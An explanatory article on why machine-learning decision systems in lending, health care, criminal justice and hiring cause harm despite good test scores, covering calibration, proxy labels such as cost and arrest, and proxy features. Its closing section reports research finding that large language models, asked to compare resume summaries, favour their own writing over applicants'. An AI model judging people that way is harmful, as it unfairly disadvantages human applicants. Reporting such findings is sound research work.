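# Proxy variables, feedback loops and distribution shift: how machine-learning systems that pass their tests cause harm

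## Why a model can pass its tests and still do harm

Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces increasingly base decisions on predictions. A bank estimates the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, and a police force estimates where the next burglaries will take place. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this practice predictive optimization when the prediction is about an individual. For *Against Predictive Optimization*, they searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 examples, including the online lender Upstart, the hiring platform HireVue and COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for American judges. Developers sell such systems largely on their accuracy, which they can measure before anyone uses the product. But accurate predictions do not guarantee that the resulting decisions help people, which is much harder to measure.

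### From records to decisions

A lender, for example, builds a model from records of past loans. For each borrower, the records hold *features*, which are facts known at the time of application, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. They also hold a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted within two years. Someone has to choose the label, and the choice matters because the quantity the lender cares about (the *target*) may not be in the records. Upstart's target, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is creditworthiness, but its model predicts repayment or future salary.

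The lender's analysts then split the records. They fit the model to one part, the training data, by having a computer adjust a formula until its outputs agree as closely as possible with the labels. Usually they build several versions and compare them on a slice of the training data that they have set aside. They leave the rest of the records alone until the end, when they use them to measure the finished model in the *held-out test*. A flexible formula can reproduce the cases it was fitted to almost perfectly, so its accuracy on those cases would prove nothing about how it will do on the next applicant. For this reason Suresh and Guttag (2019), who describe the whole cycle step by step in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, insist that analysts keep the test data out of every earlier stage.

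For a new applicant, the finished model produces a *score*, typically a probability of default. To turn the score into a decision, the lender picks a *threshold*, say 8%, and refuses anyone whose score is above it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the following notation. A person has features X, the model assigns an estimated risk R̂(X), and the simplest decision rule acts on everyone whose R̂(X) is above a threshold t. The outcome Y comes later. The threshold depends on factors outside the model, such as the cost of a default compared with the profit on a good loan, or the number of places in a treatment programme. Often a loan officer or a judge reviews the score and can overrule the result.

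After a year or two, the outcomes of the new loans are known. The lender adds them to its records and retrains the model on the enlarged set, which completes the cycle. Suresh and Guttag point out that by then the model's earlier decisions have affected the world the new records come from.

### Accuracy, recall, AUC and calibration

Suppose that 3,000 people apply to this lender, in three groups of 1,000, and that the model estimates the groups' default risks at 2%, 6% and 10%. To test the model, the lender accepts everybody and waits to see who defaults. The actual default rates are 4%, 12% and 20%, which means 40, 120 and 200 defaults, or 360 in all.

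*Accuracy* is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right. With the threshold at 8%, the model flags the riskiest group as future defaulters and clears the other two. Its predictions are right for the 200 people in the flagged group who default and the 1,840 people in the other groups who repay, so its accuracy is 2,040 out of 3,000, or 68%. When an outcome is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is, so a worthless model that flagged nobody would reach 88%.

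*Recall* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged. Here it flagged 200 of 360 defaulters, so recall is 56%. The lender can raise recall by lowering the threshold. At 4%, the model flags two groups and recall rises to 89%, but 1,680 of the 2,000 people it now flags would have repaid. There is no technical answer to whether missing a defaulter is worse than flagging someone who would have repaid. In its online machine-learning course, Google tells developers to decide by the costs, benefits and risks of the specific problem.

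Both figures change with the threshold, so researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on it. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random case that had the outcome above a random case that did not, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the 3,000 borrowers, the AUC is 0.67. It is well below 1 because the model cannot separate people within a group. But the model has put the three groups in the right order, and no other ordering of them would score higher.

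*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual rates: of the cases given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. The model is miscalibrated at every level of risk, since each risk it predicts is half the true one. The AUC does not reveal this error. If the analysts doubled every score, the calibration would become perfect, but the AUC would stay at 0.67 because the order of the borrowers would be the same. *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) makes the general point that any rescaling of the risks that preserves their order leaves a ranking measure unchanged, so a model can rank almost perfectly and still give systematically wrong probabilities.

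For a lender that acts on probabilities the difference is expensive. With an 8% ceiling it accepts the groups scored at 2% and 6%, expects 80 defaults and gets 160. Correct scores would have led it to stop after the safest group. So 120 people end up in default on loans that the lender's own rule, applied to the true risks, would have denied them. (The same rule would have turned away 880 people who repaid, which is the price of any threshold.)

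Real models show the same gap. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that British doctors have used to predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on two million patients, their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would select 110.

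In lending, da Silva and Alvares refitted a published model of default on the peer-to-peer platform Bondora. The original evaluation had reported only a ranking measure, a relative of the AUC for outcomes that arrive over time. Both versions of the model failed a formal test of calibration, but the test assumes that loans leave the data early for reasons unrelated to default risk, and borrowers who repay ahead of schedule may well break that assumption. The version that ranked borrowers slightly better (0.656 against 0.650) also had the larger error in its probabilities, though with only two models this could easily be chance. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores for heart surgery, calibration is also the performance measure that medical machine-learning studies most often leave out.

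The lender should check calibration in the held-out test, but that check may not catch this error. Van Calster and colleagues note that when analysts test a model on records from the same source as its training data, the average predicted risk will match the average outcome. Suppose the old loans date from good years, in which the three groups did default at 2%, 6% and 10%. The held-out test would then have shown perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.66. In use, with every default rate doubled, the AUC is 0.67, so a manager who tracks it would see a slight improvement.

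This is a *silent failure*, a loss of quality that raises no error and does not appear in the figures the operator watches. Missed payments will eventually reveal the problem, but a two-year loan can take most of two years to go bad, and the lender keeps approving new loans in the meantime. In worse cases, the watched figure stays good because of the damage. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that doctors who follow a model can make a group of patients worse off while the model's AUC holds steady or rises.

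### From a good score to a good deployment

Harm here means a bad result for the people a decision concerns: a loan refused to someone who would have repaid it, a job refused to someone who would have done it well, credit the borrower cannot afford, police attention directed at the wrong people or places, or care withheld from a patient who needed it. This is broader than *allocative harm*, a term Suresh and Guttag adopt for opportunities or resources withheld from certain groups, because it includes resources wrongly granted, such as an unaffordable loan, and wrongful refusals whatever the applicant's group. Models and people both make mistakes, so any system for making these decisions will cause some harm of this kind. This section explains harm that a model's good test score did not reveal.

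A well-known example is the sepsis alarm made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the alarm. Outside researchers then measured an AUC of 0.63 in 2021, according to Wang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues add that the alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it went off for 18% of all hospital patients.

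A developer who offers a test result as a reason to deploy a model is implicitly arguing that, because the model predicted the label well on held-out cases, decisions based on its predictions will serve their purpose without undue harm. That inference depends on at least five further premises.

1. **The label is what matters.** This fails when the label is a *proxy target*, a recorded stand-in for something nobody measured, as when an American health-care algorithm looked for the sickest patients by predicting their costs.
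2. **An average metric shows who bears the errors.** A lender's overall figures can be excellent while its mistaken refusals fall mainly on the residents of a few postcodes.
3. **Cases with recorded outcomes represent those that the model will decide.** A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so both its training data and its test leave them out.
4. **Acting on predictions changes neither the records nor the outcomes.** Police find more crime where a model sends them to patrol, and a borrower who pays a higher interest rate because of a bad score may default because of the rate.
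5. **Future cases resemble past ones.** A recession can turn a 6% risk into a 12% risk while the application forms look the same as ever.

The sections that follow test these premises in this order.

None of the five premises is absurd, and in some settings all of them are roughly true. But a held-out test gives almost no evidence for them, because the held-out records use the same label as the training records, come from the same pool of accepted borrowers and the same years, and were shaped by the same past decisions. Analysts can directly check only the premise about who bears the errors, by breaking down the held-out results by group, and only if they know which group each person belongs to.

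Statisticians can sometimes replace strong assumptions with weaker ones. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) observe that models with strong held-out results routinely do worse in new settings. They show how to estimate a model's error in a new population before deployment, using old cases that only sometimes have outcomes and new cases that never do. The method assumes that past decision-makers selected cases only on recorded features, and that the same features imply the same risk in both populations. Analysts cannot test either assumption directly with the data they have, so someone must justify both using knowledge of how the records were produced.

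The right remedy depends on which premise has failed. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose model marks down female job candidates also collects more records of women, but it doesn't help. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings are slanted against women in the same way as the old ones, so the model learns the same slant. For a similar reason, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat validity as something to establish before fairness. A model is valid in this sense if it predicts what its users think it predicts. If a model actually predicts arrest, it is hard to say whether it treats people fairly with respect to crime.

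Analysts now hand part of this work to language models. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and employment. In each setting, past interventions had influenced the recorded outcomes. A child whose family received services after an investigation may look low-risk in the records because the services worked, but the agency wants to know the risk if it does nothing. One acceptable solution is to train only on cases without an intervention, assuming that the recorded features account for who received one.

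Without a hint in the prompt, the six older models never solved the problem for child welfare or health care. The five newer models solved it in 78% of their employment answers, 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. A lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause of the failures, because in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers the text acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of the answers were correct. For the newer models, a plain description of the intervention and the intended use was nearly always enough.

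## Proxy targets: when the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

The first premise, that the label is what matters, often fails because the real target isn't in the records. Hospital records don't show how much care each patient needs, and courts have a list of the arrests that follow people's release but not of the offences they commit. Developers therefore train the model on a proxy target, a recorded outcome that stands in for the real one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions looked for benefit fraud using a label that showed whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted as fraud.

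### What a perfect model of the wrong label gets wrong

Write Y* for the target, Y for the label and X for the features. The label equals the target plus whatever separates the two, so Y = Y* + (Y − Y*). Averaging over everyone with the same features gives

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X],

where E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with features X. The left-hand side is what a perfect model of the label would output. The first term on the right is what the decision-maker wants to know. The second is the average label error among people with those features, and it goes into the score in full. More data brings the model closer to the left-hand side, so it reproduces the error more faithfully. The held-out test does not reveal the error either, because it also compares the model's output with Y.

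The damage depends on how the error varies with X. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of height. Misreadings of a ruler go both ways and average out, so the second term is zero. But on dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. A model trained on those profiles would overestimate everyone's height, and men's most of all.

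If the average error is the same for every X, all scores shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. With yes-or-no labels, random errors can shift scores by different amounts. If clerks enter the wrong outcome for a random 10% of cases, a true risk of p appears as 0.1 + 0.8p, so a risk of 5% looks like 14% while a risk of 50% still looks like 50%. The scores are less well calibrated, but a higher true risk still gets a higher score.

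Label error that differs between groups can change how patients are ranked. Suppose two groups of patients have equal need, but the health system spends 100 dollars per unit of need on the first group and 70 on the second. A programme for the sickest patients admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least 7,000 dollars, and the model predicts cost perfectly. Patients in the first group get in at a need of 70, and patients in the second at a need of 100. A patient in the second group with a need of 80 stays out, although equally sick patients in the first group get in. If we express need in dollars at the first group's rate, this patient's target is 8,000, the label is 5,600 and the label error is −2,400.

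No test against cost would catch this. In both groups, patients with a predicted cost of 7,000 dollars go on to cost 7,000 dollars, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall and within each group. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a label as biased if people from different groups with the same score still differ on the target when a model predicts the label as well as possible for every group. Here they differ by 30 units of need.

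Mhasawade and colleagues point out that improving the predictions for each group can create the unfairness. If the two groups were the same size and the model could not tell them apart, it would learn an average of 85 dollars per unit and admit people from both groups at a need of about 82. The label's bias enters the scores only through features that reveal the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a matching pattern across several datasets. Label bias harmed fairness more where the features strongly revealed group membership, and had no significant effect in data from COMPAS, where they revealed it weakly.

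### Health costs as a label for health needs

The example simplifies what Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial product, one of a class that American health systems apply to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Its scores help to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In the health system they studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

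The researchers had the commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores, which outsiders rarely see, along with the patients' later medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The researchers compared the spending and health of Black and White patients with the same score.

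The algorithm looked unbiased on spending, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to cost similar amounts. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that they had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

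The cause was unequal spending on equally sick people. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The raw averages do not show this gap because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average, according to an earlier abstract of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019).

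The team simulated a programme without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation ranks people by illnesses that doctors recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no real model could know in advance. The result is therefore better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for a repaired algorithm.

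A test of other labels comes closer to such a forecast. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients in the remaining third. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label the model learned | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
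|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained to predict. But if a hospital switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions, the patients it selected would account for almost as much of the avoidable cost as before, and the share of them who are Black would nearly double.

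Doctors had the final say on most admissions, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at the same enrolment rate for each score would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. Under the old label, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at equal scores. The new label reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

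There were sensible reasons to predict cost. Insurers record it accurately, the programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. The 2019 abstract distinguishes a badly measured label from a badly chosen one, and treats cost as badly chosen. The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, so a buyer could not defend the label by saying that cost was the real target. If cost were the target, the label error would be zero, and any objection would be to the buyer's goal.

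### Arrest as a label for offending

Criminal justice is a harder case, because there is no blood test for offending. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, for a misdemeanour or a felony. This label misses every offence that does not lead to an arrest, and it counts the arrests of innocent people. (Police forces also use arrest and incident counts to direct patrols, which raises a further problem that a later section takes up.)

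There is ample evidence that arrests for drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to watch, exaggerate offending by Black people. Many researchers have therefore preferred to check risk scores against arrests for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that choice on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender, so arrests understated Black offenders' share of these crimes. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape.

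Geography explains much of the racial gap in arrest rates. In Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each of the two areas, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so statewide, assaults by Black offenders were much less likely to lead to an arrest. Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. Averaged across the states, 73% of murders led to an arrest but only 29% of rapes did, so a score trained on arrests could badly understate the risk that sex offenders pose.

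These figures cover only crimes that came to police attention, and some agencies may not report incidents that end without an arrest. The figures therefore cannot establish the direction of the error, even for violence, but they are a reason not to assume one without checking.

This bears on a long dispute about whether fairer risk scores endanger the public. Critics of fairness constraints (rules that limit how far a model's outputs may differ between groups) say that the constraints reduce accuracy, so courts would release more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that researchers measure this loss against re-arrest, and that a biased measure can't show how much the constraints reduce safety. They are right, because this follows directly from the decomposition. They also argue that a constrained model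 can predict actual violent crime better. That claim is less certain, because it holds only if the constraint counteracts the label error, and the arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found suggest that for robbery and assault it might add to the error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves note that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes.

Courts could choose a different label. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, points out that convictions, unlike arrests, have passed through a court's scrutiny. But convictions still begin with arrests, so they reflect most of the same differences in policing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, considers outcomes more reliable when they depend less on police resources, as failing to appear in court does.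 Failure to appear is a much less distorted label, but it measures a different risk, and a judge who fears that a defendant will hurt someone learns little from the chance that he will miss a hearing.

### How an extra feature can make a score worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, assuming that useful information helps and the model can ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that this assumption can fail when the label is biased. Their main example is a person's neighbourhood.

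Suppose two people have each been arrested four times in the past five years. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first person's neighbourhood and one in ten in the second's, so the first has committed about 20 offences and the second about 40. Suppose also that people like them average 30 offences in both neighbourhoods, and that over the next five years each person moves halfway back towards that average. The first will then commit 25 offences and the second 35, but we should expect 5 arrests for the first and 3.5 for the second. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will rate the first person as the greater risk, even though the second will commit more offences. Without neighbourhood as an input, the model would give both the same score, which is a smaller error.

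More generally, suppose a model already has features X and analysts are considering adding a feature Z. Suppose also that, among people with the same X, Z goes up with the label and down with the target, or the reverse. Then, if the best prediction of the label is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a smaller average squared error on the target. When the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, the conventional advice holds and extra features do no harm. Analysts can calculate from their data how Z relates to the label, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the target.

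Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. The re-arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offending under a range of assumptions. A model using only age and past arrests predicted offending better than one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, provided that people from such areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. If they were instead more likely to reoffend, and the difference was large enough, the model with the extra information predicted better, so the results don't establish which model a court should use.

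The evidence from health care is firmer because the researchers could check the scores against a measure of illness. Using a synthetic copy of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and a smaller one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients for the programme. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted cost would have had no reason to choose the smaller one.

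### Labels for a good employee

An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but the most convenient label is whether past recruiters hired a similar applicant. A model trained on that label predicts the recruiters' decisions. Coston cites two well-known failures. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down applicants from women's colleges, and an admissions program at St George's Medical School in London screened out women and ethnic minorities, as it had learned to do from earlier decisions. In both cases, a test against past decisions would have counted agreement with them as accuracy.

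Supervisors' ratings are closer to the target because they concern actual work. But they also reflect the supervisor's prejudices, and Obermeyer and colleagues list them among the labels likely to produce the kind of bias they found in health care. A more objective record does not necessarily avoid bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work, this label counts against them even when they do the job better than their colleagues.

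Length of stay has a similar weakness. Personnel files record it precisely, and companies have reason to predict it because turnover is expensive, but people leave because a manager treats them badly, a better employer wants them or they cannot find childcare. If a company drives women out of its engineering teams, a model trained on length of stay will rate women as poor hires. Ratings and length of stay also exist only for people the company hired, which is a separate problem covered in the section on selective labels.

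A hiring model that treats men's and women's applications differently may have been trained on unbiased labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that this can happen when something relevant to the job differs between men and women on average but is missing from the features, so the model uses gendered details of the application in its place. The paper suggests this as an alternative explanation for one widely reported hiring algorithm. An employer with such a model needs to find out whether the cause is biased labels or a missing feature, because correcting the labels will not supply the feature.

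### Comparing one proxy with another

One could object that every label is a proxy, so it may seem arbitrary to condemn one of them. The count of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues used to show the flaw in the cost label, includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. Need is also a proxy, since a health system should give extra care to the patients who would benefit most, and selecting by need assumes that these are the sickest.

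Jacobs and Wallach use measurement theory, which psychologists and other social scientists developed to measure things like intelligence and political ideology. They call the unobservable quantity being measured a *construct*. They ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct has not changed, and whether it has *construct validity*, meaning roughly that it captures the construct and not something else. Random error makes a measure less reliable. They cite a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" that scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Systematic error reduces validity, which they break down into seven aspects.

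| Aspect of validity | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up other constructs more than it should? |
| Predictive | Does it predict other things related to the construct? |
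| Hypothesis | Does it bear out interesting hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when someone acts on it? |

On this view validity is a matter of degree, so some labels are better than others even though all of them fall short. Cost passes the first test easily, because sick patients do cost more. It does badly on content, since it reflects access to care as well as health, and on prediction, since Black and White patients with equal costs are not equally healthy. Diagnosis counts have errors too, but they probably understate the health gap, because if Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illness goes undiagnosed. The blood tests, which do not depend on a diagnosis, also support the finding.

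Agreement between measures is useful evidence only if they do not share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools trained on arrests, and that this would give a false sense of security. Mhasawade and colleagues work out when a second label is informative. Suppose the label depends on the target and is connected to group membership only through it. If two groups with the same score differ on that label, they must also differ on the target. Finding no difference on the label is weaker evidence that the groups have the same target, because the label may be too noisy to show a real difference.

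Coston has turned one of the seven aspects, discriminant validity, into a statistical test. The analyst chooses an outcome that the model should not predict, such as race, recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, and checks whether it predicts the intended outcomes better than that one. Coston applied the test to a law-school admissions model that used test scores and college grades to predict above-median first-year grades. The model's AUC was 0.63 for those grades and 0.89 for whether the student was white. It failed the test for race, as did a version trained to hide race.

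Part of that failure may come from the data. White students make up 93% of the sample, so even a worthless score, recalibrated to give everyone a 93% chance of being white, would have a small error for nearly all students. The AUC is more persuasive evidence here because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. For COMPAS, the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The formal test was inconclusive on age and race. Coston adds that passing the test would not have made re-arrest a good proxy for crime, since the outcome a model distinctly predicts can still be the wrong one.

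The best check is to measure the target properly for some people, even if measuring it for everyone would cost too much. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this, and point out that a sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which features or labels do harm. An employer could pay for careful, independent assessments of work in a few offices and see which of its routine records most closely matches those assessments.

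Organisations that have measured both the proxy and the real outcome in the past can use those measurements to adjust new proxy estimates. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) observe that a confidence interval for a proxy gives little information about the real outcome, however closely the two usually move together. Their method calculates the difference between the proxy-based and outcome-based estimates for each past experiment or period. It then uses the average difference to correct the next proxy estimate, and the variation in the differences to widen its confidence interval. Because the method works on totals and averages, a hospital could use it to estimate how far off a cost-based figure for a whole clinic is likely to be, but not to identify which patients the score has misjudged. It also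 assumes that the next setting resembles the earlier ones.

For most crimes no such history exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mention two of the few exceptions. Researchers have used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people actually speed, and found that the rate of speeding tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after accounting for actual speeding. In Seattle, others used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did.

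## Proxy features: when inputs stand in for characteristics the model is not given

The second premise, that an average metric shows who bears the errors, can also fail, because even a model with the right label can make most of its mistakes at the expense of one group. Leaving characteristics such as race and sex out of the model, as American law requires lenders to do, may not prevent this, because other inputs can act as *proxy features*, which carry information about a characteristic the model is not given. A postcode may indicate race, and a first name usually indicates sex. A degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, indicates both.

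### Why deleting the column does not delete the information

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and write r_A(X) and r_B(X) for the true risks of their members with features X. A model that never sees the group, but predicts the label as well as X allows, will output

E[Y | X] = P(A | X) · r_A(X) + P(B | X) · r_B(X),

where P(A | X) is the chance that someone with features X belongs to group A. Deleting the group column leaves these probabilities in the formula. Nobody has to program the model to estimate them. If the groups' outcomes differ, any combination of inputs that tracks the group will improve the fit to the labels, so training gives it weight. The combination can be very informative, as in the law-school admissions model that Coston tested, whose scores indicated whether a student was white far better than they predicted grades.

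For a member of group A, the true risk differs from this "blind" score by P(B | X) · (r_A(X) − r_B(X)). If people with the same features have the same risk in both groups, the error is zero. If their risks differ, the error depends on how well the features predict group membership. If they predict it almost perfectly, the error nearly disappears, but the model gives people almost the same scores as it would if it had the group column. If they predict it poorly, each person's score moves towards the other group's risk. The errors in the two groups cancel out on average, so the model remains perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole.

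### Why a feature predicts the outcome

Some features help predict an outcome only because they indicate group membership. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied for a job, and recruiters accepted 30% of the men and 15% of the women. Half of the women's résumés mentioned a women's club, and those women were accepted at the same rate as the other women. If developers delete the sex column and train a model only on whether a résumé mentions the club, it will predict a 15% chance of acceptance for résumés that do and 28% for those that don't. If they kept sex as an input, the club would add nothing to the prediction.

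Other features are predictive in their own right but are more common in one group. Suppose 12% of people with heavy debts default and 4% of people with light debts do, whichever group they belong to, and that 20% of group A and 50% of group B have heavy debts. A lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8% will refuse 20% of group A and 50% of group B. The refusal rates differ, but every score matches the true default rate for people with that level of debt, and adding group membership as an input would not change any score.

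A feature can also mean different things in different groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women have a long gap in their employment. Most of these 100 men had lost their jobs, and 14% of the 100 default. Most of these 300 women had been raising children, and 6% of the 300 default. A model that is not given sex scores all 400 people at their combined default rate of 8%, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. If the lender refuses anyone with a score above 7%, it refuses all 400, including the 300 women, whose actual default rate is below that limit.

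An analyst who knows everyone's group can distinguish these cases by adding the group column back to the model. The club then loses its weight, debt keeps its weight, and the employment gap needs a different weight for each sex. Real features often combine these cases. For example, a postcode may predict default partly because it indicates race and partly because the largest local employer has just closed.

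### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known example of proxy features comes from Amazon, which set out in 2014 to automate its search for job candidates. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on five anonymous people familiar with the project. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data came from ten years of applications, mostly from men.

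By 2015, Amazon had realised that its tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, in effect deleting a few more columns. But the models also favoured résumés with verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared. Dastin's sources said there was no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways.

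Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. Bias was only one reason, as the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and gave almost random results. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence of what a model can learn from old résumés, but it does not show that any woman lost a job because of the tool.

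### Writing style as a stand-in for quality

An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model which of two applicants looks stronger, instead of training its own model on old résumés. Many applicants use the same language models to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested how models judge their own writing against a person's. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common and had nine models each write a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the document. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's, without being told which was which, and chose the stronger.

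The larger models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B, and two Chinese models, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. After adjustments for length, tone and other measurable qualities of the text, they preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own version 91% of the time and the person's 9%. The bias was weaker in small models, at 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, and absent in the smallest, LLaMA-3.2-1B.

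The models may write better summaries in ways that the adjustments miss. To check, the researchers asked 18 people to judge a sample. The three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written ones. However, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, so some of the effect could be a general preference for machine-written prose, and "self-preference" may be too narrow a name.

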